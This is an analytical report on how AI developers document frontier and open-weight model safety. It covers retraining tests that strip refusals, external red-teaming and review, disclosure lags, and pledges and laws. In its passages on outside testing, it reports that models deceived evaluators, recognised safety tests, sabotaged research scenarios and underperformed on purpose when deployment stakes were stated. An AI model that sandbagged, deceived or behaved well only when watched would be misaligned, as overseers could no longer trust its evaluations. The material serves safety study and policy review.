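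The first stage applies to any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is ten times higher.

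A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations used in training as six times the active parameters times the tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. For Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 8 × 10²³, a twelfth of the EU threshold. Small open models like Phi and Aion Instruct therefore fall well below it.

MAI-Thinking-1 may also fall below the EU's threshold. Its 35 billion active parameters and 33.6 trillion fragments give about 7 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks for rewards. That stage might have taken it past the threshold, but the report doesn't give a total. A total below the threshold could explain why Microsoft treated dangerous-capability tests as out of scope. But Microsoft also describes the framework as covering its "most advanced" models,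 and MAI-Thinking-1 seems to be one of those.

The framework has no separate rule for releasing weights. However, it requires Microsoft to encrypt a high-risk model's weights and restrict access to them, which in practice would make an open release very difficult.

### Do small models need less documentation?

Microsoft justifies leaving small models out by saying that it develops many models, some built for speed and low cost, and wants to concentrate its severe-risk work on those most likely to be dangerous. Smaller models still go through its general responsible AI programme, which the company describes in a regular Responsible AI Transparency Report. That report covers company-wide processes and can't replace results for a particular model.

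The argument is reasonable for a model like Aion Instruct. A model with 2.3 billion parameters can't store much specialist knowledge, and an attacker could download far more capable open models. A full set of biology tests would cost a lot and probably find nothing.

The argument from size is less convincing for Phi. Microsoft has long promoted the family as proof that careful training can make small models as good as much larger ones, and it says the March model matches or exceeds systems many times its size, as VentureBeat reported. If that is true, size is a poor guide to what the model can do. Relying on size could also be misleading for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. It uses only 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters at a time, but Microsoft considered its skills sensitive enough to vet every customer. General benchmarks could also miss the abilities of a specialized model like this, and Microsoft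 says it intends to move its early-warning tests towards direct measures of dangerous abilities.

The argument also covers only severe risks. A small model can still encourage self-harm or produce hate speech, and it may reach more people than a large one. In a trial that began in November, Edge lets websites call Aion Instruct on a visitor's device. For such a model, failure rates on ordinary harmful requests matter more than the results of a weapons test.

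Even for severe risks, a short statement would take little work, because developers routinely run general benchmarks on new models. Microsoft could say in each Phi card that the model fell below the framework's early-warning level and give the scores. Readers would then know that Microsoft had considered these risks.

### The filled grid

The Phi column covers the Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning reports, which, like the MAI documents, describe text-only models. It doesn't cover the March 2026 vision model.

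| Item | Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning (open) | MAI-Thinking-1 (closed) | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety evaluations | Result with method: failure rates in simulated conversations | Result with method: jailbreak rates beside three rivals | Conclusion only: comparable to other Microsoft models |
| Severe-risk evaluations | Absent | Absent: declared out of scope | Result with method for public cyber benchmarks, with safety training on; conclusion only for red-teaming |
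| Behaviour evaluations | Absent | Absent for deception and flattery | Absent |
| Stated reasoning for release | Conclusion only: follows company principles | Conclusion only: internal pass marks, values unpublished | Conclusion only: restricted access and safeguards, no success rates |

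## Tests of what open weights become after hostile retraining

Most published safety results are for a model as its developer released it, but people will also use modified versions of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b before and after training it to be as dangerous as they could make it. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, human experts scored about 20%, and the retrained model scored higher than the experts.

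In an adversarial fine-tuning test, a developer retrains its own model as an attacker might and measures the result before release. Closed models need this test less because attackers usually can't retrain them, though they can try to trick a model into answering or split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. However, some firms let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated several retraining attacks that way. OpenAI (2025) mentions in the gpt-oss card that it ran benchmarks on a maliciously retrained version of o4-mini, a closed model, but doesn't give the results.

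### OpenAI's study

Wallace and colleagues, all of OpenAI, published their study on 5 August 2025, the day the company released the gpt-oss weights. They asked how capable a retrained gpt-oss would be compared with existing models, how far stronger methods could raise its scores, and how easily someone could apply those methods after release. They left it to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to judge the risk. The group reviewed the results after outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, had commented on a draft.

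The study covers biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Wallace and colleagues left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below its High threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. They also expected little gain from more training, since gpt-oss had already been trained on many software and research tasks. That expectation is plausible, but they did not test it.

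In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. It also assumed that the attacker could not build a similar model from scratch, because a group that could would have little need for gpt-oss.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without making it worse at general science questions. They then trained it to do better in biology, using specialist material and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. They published only a general description of this process and kept the retrained weights private.

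The biology tests compared the retrained model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse. The o3 version stood in for what an attacker might extract from a closed model through jailbreaks. For comparison, the cybersecurity tests used only the ordinary o3, which refused less than 1% of the time.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against open models |
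|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology questions | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (faults in published lab procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (faults in unpublished procedures) | Lower | Above all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| Four outside tests run with SecureBio, on average | About level | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing; the others not tested |
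| Professional-level hacking challenges | Three points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, without hints | Both zero | Not compared |

The three-point gap on hacking challenges comes from the gpt-oss card. The card's results don't exactly match the paper's because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of the model. In the card, o3 also leads on tacit knowledge. On the simulated networks, the paper implies that models had some success when given hints, but the card reports none.

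The retraining helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Even after extra training in finding faults in laboratory procedures, the model did worse than the human experts on that task. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help either.

In cybersecurity, the improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error. gpt-oss had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing added little because the retrained model didn't try it 74% of the time and found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. No other method tested added more than four percentage points.

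They concluded that, on average, the retrained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. They also concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models, but would not significantly advance them.

The study doesn't support a similar conclusion about cybersecurity, because it doesn't compare gpt-oss with other open models in that area. The results indicate that the model was no better at hacking than o3, but not whether it was better than the models attackers could already download.

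### Does "below o3" justify the release?

If o3 was below High and the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, then the retrained gpt-oss was also below High. This holds even if the two models are equally capable, so the SecureBio results don't undermine it. But the argument depends on the accuracy of o3's rating, on whether the tests measure the right abilities, and on whether attackers could retrain the model much more effectively than OpenAI did.

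A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Most of OpenAI's tests are harmless substitutes for difficult steps in that process, and they measure the model's answers rather than what a novice could do with them. Meta had tried to measure what people could do with Llama 3.1's help by having volunteers plan fictitious attacks. A test score is much easier to obtain, but deciding how it relates to the danger requires judgement. The study also doesn't show how far o3 was below High, so readers can't tell how much room there was for error.

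The assumption about attackers becomes less reliable over time because people may find better ways to use the same weights. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model's potential because their training sets were small and their tools were simple. For example, their hacking material included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also suggest that training the model on more specialist knowledge might help an attacker more than the practice they gave it.

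Cheaper computing would help attackers too. Wallace and colleagues estimated how the share of professional hacking challenges solved would grow with the number of attempts, *k*, using the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for related failures. A model that fails once often fails the same way again, so each retry adds less than an independent attempt would. Suppose *p* is 10%. If attempts were independent (α = 1), about 13 would be enough to solve 75% of the challenges. If α were 0.5, it would take about 173.

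For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many in private, for instance when searching public code for flaws, but that the number would discourage someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, the private search would become much more practical, but the risk of detection on a live system would be much the same.

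The result is more reassuring because OpenAI assumed a well-funded, skilled attacker. Few novices have a million dollars' worth of computing time or the expertise to assemble the training data. But a novice needs neither if a skilled group retrains the model and shares it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In biology, the budget may also matter less than it seems, since most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing, not from the specialist training.

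The "below o3" result was therefore good evidence about what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about later years. Gpt-oss may become more useful to attackers by then, but they may also have stronger open models to choose from, which would make gpt-oss less important.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second conclusion is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another prevents little harm. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about open weights after publishing them.

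"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" makes a cautious comparison, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals. But the paper acknowledges that test scores leave out other reasons to prefer a model, such as how easy it is to run or retrain and how often it makes things up. An attacker might choose gpt-oss-120b, which needs only one graphics card, over an equally capable model that needs a rack of them.

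The argument is much weaker as a general rule. If a score of 60 on some test marks serious danger and the best open model scores 40, a developer could release a model that scores 44 and correctly say that it adds little. A competitor could then compare its own model with that one and release it at 48. After five such releases, the best open model would score 60, though no single release raised the score by more than four points. Measurement error makes these increases easier to miss, since Wallace and colleagues report margins of several points on some tests, and a four-point increase could be mistaken for no increase.

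Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually reach High or Critical. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by also requiring the model to stay below High. Google's framework is more permissive because it lets the company consider what other public models can do even when its own model has reached a danger threshold.

Developers could instead compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date. This would show the cumulative increase but not what the latest release adds. A fixed danger threshold avoids the problem if developers keep to it when competitors don't. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues. They call for methods that make weights harder to retrain for harm, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber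 threats.

### What the other firms report

No other open model from the four firms has a confirmed test like OpenAI's. In the table, "absent" means the documents contain no such test, and "not established" means it is unclear whether the developer published one.

| Open model | Adversarial fine-tuning test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Present: a separate paper and a summary in the card |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard | Not repeated: OpenAI relies on the gpt-oss results |
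| Google Gemma 3 | Absent |
| Google Gemma 4 | Absent from the card and technical report |
| Meta Llama 4 | No result in the model card |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | Not established |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | Not mentioned in the launch post, which refers readers to the model card for detailed results |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | Absent |
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Not established |

Casper and colleagues reviewed the most-downloaded open model families of 2025 and knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported a hostile-retraining test before release. The entries for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 are consistent with this finding.

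The test matters most for Muse Spark Open. Meta had already rated the closed Muse Spark high risk in biology without safeguards, so if the open model has similar knowledge, Meta doesn't need to retrain it to show that it could be dangerous. It would be more useful to measure how much work it takes to undo the additional safety training. Meta could include the result in the full evaluation report it has promised. PyTorch announced support for further training of the model, including reinforcement learning, the general method OpenAI used in its study.

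### What closed-model documents report instead

Developers of closed models often test a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI has made such versions of several closed models, including ChatGPT agent, and Meta did the same for Muse Spark. These tests show what a model can already do, but not what it could learn from further training. For gpt-oss, specialist training contributed only a small part of the gain in biology, so testing a closed model with web access and no refusals may come close to a full retraining test in that area.

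Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also has an appendix on how often models refused or hit errors in the cyber tests. Readers can use those rates to judge whether a low score reflects a lack of skill. Microsoft left them out for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

Closed-model documents also cover safeguards such as filters and account bans, but these support a release decision only while the developer controls access. The nearest equivalent for open weights would be to measure how long trained-in safeguards last under hostile retraining. OpenAI's study doesn't measure this because it was meant to test how capable the model could become once the safeguards were gone.

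### What researchers want developers to report

In their March 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues group the technical safeguards that matter particularly for open weights into five categories. They then checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded model families had reported about each:

| Category | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
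| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of altered versions of the model | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

The counts measure whether developers mentioned a safeguard, not whether it worked. Casper and colleagues want more detail on data filtering because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering took. The gpt-oss card omits the amount of data removed, but Wallace and colleagues partly fill that gap by reporting that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. They found no substantial effect from the reduction, since o4-mini, which had no such reduction, performed about as well as gpt-oss on general and biological tests.

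Casper and colleagues cite more successful experiments by other researchers, in which filtering training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They suggest that the results depend on how the filtering is done. A model without that knowledge could still answer questions when given a suitable document, so filtering offers less protection if the model can search the web.

Some researchers want developers to test altered models for more than the effects of fine-tuning, because compressing a model, merging it with another or removing parts of it can also weaken its safeguards. In its tests, OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and briefly tried a few other methods. A developer that tests only one attack might build a safeguard that stops that attack and little else. No standard procedure exists yet, and researchers disagree on whether to measure an attacker's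 effort in training steps, computing power or something else.

According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance to hostile retraining that independent attackers have confirmed lasted several hundred training steps. Even several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a developer could make a weak safeguard sound strong by reporting the number of steps without the cost.

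Tracing copies matters because documentation can become separated from the model it describes. *Optime 30B*, a Hugging Face page by the user arpecious, reproduces Meta's Muse Glimmer card under a different model name. A reader can't tell from the card alone whether someone has altered a copy's weights, in which case the original developer's safety results may no longer apply.

A developer that can't justify OpenAI's full test could remove the model's refusals, give it web access and rerun a few severe-risk tests for much less than the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed.

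## Who outside the firm checked the models

OpenAI designed, ran and wrote up its own retraining study of gpt-oss, so readers have good reason to ask who else examined it. Developers use "external testing" and "external review" for several arrangements, some of which let outsiders find out far more than others.

### Four kinds of outside check

In independent testing, outsiders run their own tests on the model. They need access to it, ideally including its chain of thought and a version that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Such tests can reveal behaviour that the developer never looked for, or contradict the developer's own scores.

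In a methodology review, outsiders assess the developer's experiments. They need drafts, descriptions of the data, transcripts and time with the researchers, but not access to the model. They can spot a weak test or a missing comparison, but they have to trust the developer's results.

A developer can also run a benchmark that outsiders wrote, without giving them access to the model. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how Meta used PropensityBench, which was developed by researchers at Maryland, Scale AI and elsewhere. The benchmark gives a model simulated access to risky tools and applies pressure, such as scarce resources, to see whether the model uses them. Meta's closed model Muse Spark chose harmful actions less often than other leading models. With such a benchmark, the developer can't write the questions to suit its model,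 but it still controls the settings and decides whether to publish the score.

A hired red team attacks a model by hand, under conditions the developer sets. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company gave a team from HandshakeAI early access to several versions. The testers spent about 149 hours, mostly on sexual, violent and non-violent crimes and on self-harm. They couldn't see the chain of thought, and they couldn't write the opening of the model's answer, a common way to get around refusals. Nine of their 58 attempts against the Thinking mode of the Meta AI product produced content the model should have refused. After Meta changed the system, the testers retried 34 approaches that had worked on earlier versions, and two still worked.

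The exercise found faults while Meta could still fix them, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users.

The same report includes a test by Scale AI, which ran its FORTRESS benchmark on private questions that Meta could not have trained on. Scale AI is not fully independent of Meta, which bought 49% of the company in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. The risk score, where lower is better, was 20.3 for Muse Spark and 24.0 for Meta AI's Thinking mode, compared with 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thinking mode therefore did slightly worse than Muse Spark without the product's safeguards.

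### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

METR reviewed the study's methodology. OpenAI gave METR and other outside reviewers an early draft, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a retrained o4-mini. The reviewers therefore commented on early results for a closed model, and OpenAI took their advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

OpenAI limited recommendations to catastrophic risk, and to proposals for new tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. It also had to be able to act on them within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The study's assumptions about attackers also excluded some cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build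 on. This seems a realistic route to a more dangerous model, since companies often publish models they have adapted.

METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

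OpenAI's own count, in the gpt-oss card, is nine. The difference may come from a recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed.

METR marked six recommendations as urgent and considers five of them implemented. OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran all the models on it. It also added biology procedures with errors inserted by o3 to the training data, explained its assumptions about attackers, and published results for a model version trained only to stop refusing. METR also asked for charts showing how biology and cyber scores rose with more computing power per question. OpenAI supplied them for one test, and METR accepted this.

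The ProtocolQA work mattered because o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold. METR says o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. The model also fell short of the experts on a new test, TroubleshootingBench. If o3 was only just below High, OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, which rested on its being "below o3", had little room for error.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to gpt-oss as to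 its closed models. METR suggests that OpenAI could at least show its thresholds to outside reviewers before running the tests.

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its text to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The reference concerned OpenAI's response on the thresholds, the one urgent point still in dispute. METR's report on the closed GPT-5 went through a similar process, so the restriction was not specific to open-weight models.

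### Outside tests of OpenAI's closed models

Outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-5 itself. OpenAI says the subjects included long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, Apollo ran 26 evaluations and found that GPT-5's reasoning model deceived people in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests.

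In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named more outside testers, including the US and UK government AI institutes and the security firm Pattern Labs. It said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

gpt-oss did get some hands-on outside attention, since SecureBio helped to run four biology tests on the retrained model. But Apollo Research had 16 entries in its list of work for developers' system cards in August 2026, 12 of them for OpenAI, and every one was for closed models. Apollo's tests would have filled a gap in the gpt-oss card, which has no test of deception. Outside testing of the closed models has continued, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo both contributing to the GPT-6 Astra card.

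Outside testers don't always get everything they need, even for closed flagship models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5, whereas anyone who downloads gpt-oss can read all of its reasoning.

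### Apollo's tests of Muse Spark

Access to a model's reasoning matters because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) calls monitoring the chain of thought a primary way to detect this awareness.

Apollo tested Muse Spark for sabotage, covert action, deliberate underperformance and attempts to copy itself elsewhere. Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark's reasoning labeled scenarios "alignment tests" and named Apollo, and the model behaved well because its reasoning treated the scenario as a safety evaluation.

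Apollo also found that Muse Spark seldom schemed in realistic settings, but did so much more often when it had a strong goal and favourable conditions. In Apollo's tests that stated how scores would affect deployment, the model underperformed at a rate of 32%. When Meta applied similar pressure in its own biology and chemistry tests, the model's average score fell by about four percentage points. The two figures measure different things, and Apollo's tests made the stakes more explicit, but Meta's results alone would have given a milder impression.

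Apollo's tests could not show whether awareness had changed the model's behaviour, so Meta investigated that itself and found only a limited effect. Meta could not make the same comparison for its rivals' models because it had no access to their full reasoning.

These results may not apply to Muse Spark Open because it received additional safety training, which might have improved its behaviour or only its ability to recognise tests.

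### Gemini and the UK institute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It later mentioned "third-party external testers" in its safety documentation but did not name them. Google did not initially answer journalists who asked whether any government had tested the model. It later told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release.

Critics, including British lawmakers, said this broke an international pledge to assess risks before deployment. Under the pledge, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which gave Google some discretion. The practical objection is harder to answer, because an institute that receives a model after the public does can't influence the decision to release it. The critics also reasoned that if the UK institute had no early access, other outsiders probably had none either.

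If the institute had found a serious problem, Google could still have restricted or changed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has no such control over downloaded copies of a Gemma model.

Google disclosed more about Gemini 3 when it launched the model that November. It said the UK institute had received early access, and it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside assessors. But Apollo's list includes no Gemini model.

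### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
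|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
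| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment, with a public report |

The assessors can see much more than METR could in 2025, but OpenAI still limits what they publish. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

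Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar conditions. Transluce controls its own report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says talking to staff helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the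 assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

OpenAI says the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". The scopes that Mowshowitz quotes and Transluce's announcement don't mention open-weight models, but they don't exclude them either, since Apollo will have access to selected public models. The work could also become relevant to open-weight models if OpenAI later released the weights of a model from the training run that METR is studying.

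Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. Serious harm can occur while a company uses a model internally, many risks depend on the company's controls, and a model may recognise the test. The argument about controls is weaker for open weights after release, but the other two apply to both open and closed models.

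METR has also begun assessing companies as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and approved which private information it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of what the companies release. Such an assessment could easily leave out a company's open model if the company has a stronger closed one.

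### Can public testing replace prior review?

Meta names no outside reviewer in its launch post for Muse Spark Open, though it could still name one in the full report it has promised. It is unclear whether any named outsider reviewed Gemma 4, Microsoft's Phi models or Muse Glimmer before release.

Anyone can test open weights after release, which is one answer to these gaps. In some ways, people who download a model have better access than an invited assessor. They can run as many tests as they can afford, read all the model's reasoning, retrain it and examine its internal workings. They can also publish their findings without the developer's approval, and others can repeat the tests. Outsiders therefore have a good chance of exposing any errors in Meta's account of Muse Spark Open.

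The gpt-oss weights don't contain everything a reviewer needs. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert oversight, which is hard to establish without the training records. Reviewers also can't answer METR's question about the High threshold by downloading gpt-oss.

A firm that relies on public testing also depends on outsiders choosing to do it and paying for it. A popular model will attract researchers, but they may lack the money or specialist knowledge for a thorough biology assessment, and a small model may attract nobody.

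The strongest objection is that outside checks can come too late if they happen after an open release. OpenAI changed its tests on METR's advice before releasing gpt-oss, and Meta changed its product before launch because of HandshakeAI's findings. If outsiders discover a month after an open release that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer can warn people and stop distributing the model, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Publishing the discovery might also tell attackers which model to use.

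Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay can protect every user of a closed model, but a fix to an open-weight model protects everyone only if the testing happens before release.

Review before release has limits. METR worked to a tight deadline and had no say over whether OpenAI released gpt-oss, so its involvement did not mean it approved the release. A short private review may also miss faults that thousands of users would find. Public testing may well be better for finding bias, factual errors or unnecessary refusals, since the harm from any one failure is usually limited and developers can correct later models.

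For severe risks, a developer could get much of the benefit of both by offering a model through its own service first, giving selected outsiders the weights to retrain, and publishing the weights only after those outsiders report their findings. Meta did part of this when it sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 about two months before releasing the open version. But customers of a paid service can't test the effects of retraining the weights, and because of the additional safety training, the released model differed slightly from the one they had used.

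## Publication dates set against pledges and laws

If a developer publishes a safety document weeks after a model's release, people have already chosen the model and built on it without seeing the test results, and if the weights are open the developer can no longer withdraw them. The documentation lag is the number of days between a model's public release and the publication of a given safety document. For the four firms' models it ranges from zero to about four months. For several models, the developer published a short document on time and a longer one much later.

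### What the firms promised

In July 2023 Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to the text Nolan and Kahn quote, each report should include the safety evaluations, significant limits on the model's performance, its effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. That October, Google and others accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

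All four firms then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to be open with the public about how they assess risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to share the withheld details with their home governments and to explain what part outsiders play in the assessments, if any.

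These pledges don't distinguish between open and closed models, but they cover few open ones because they apply only to models at or beyond the frontier. OpenAI already had a stronger model, o3, when it released gpt-oss. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, three days after introducing its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, considers Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones. A firm that opens only its second-best models may never owe a report on an open model under the 2023 pledge. The pledge more plausibly covered Llama 4, which was Meta's flagship in April 2025.

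The pledges also set no deadline for publication, which makes it hard to prove that a late report breaks them.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers of such models from August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to a model whose weights and architecture are public under a free and open-source licence.

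Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover frontier models. The developer of a model that poses "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations, has the full set of duties whether the model's weights are open or closed. The developer must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

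A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model at about the time of release. Developers have to publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may never see a detailed safety report produced under European rules.

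California's SB 53 comes closer to banning late documents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a transparency report before or when they release the model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report. The law defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so it covers open weights.

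Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the releases discussed here. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes the future of both state laws less certain.

| Pledge or law | Models covered | Public safety results | Open weights |
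|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | More powerful than the state of the art | Yes, no deadline | Treated alike |
| Seoul, 2024 | Frontier models | Yes, with exceptions, no deadline | Treated alike |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Mostly for regulators and companies that build on the model | Partly exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk |
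| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Systemic-risk models of firms that signed | Summary, only where needed | Treated alike |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Yes, by the day of release | Treated alike |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53, from 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Treated alike |

The computing thresholds matter more to open models than the exemption does. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the total was probably below about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations (2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵), which is under the EU's threshold. OpenAI also released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it probably qualifies for the partial exemption.

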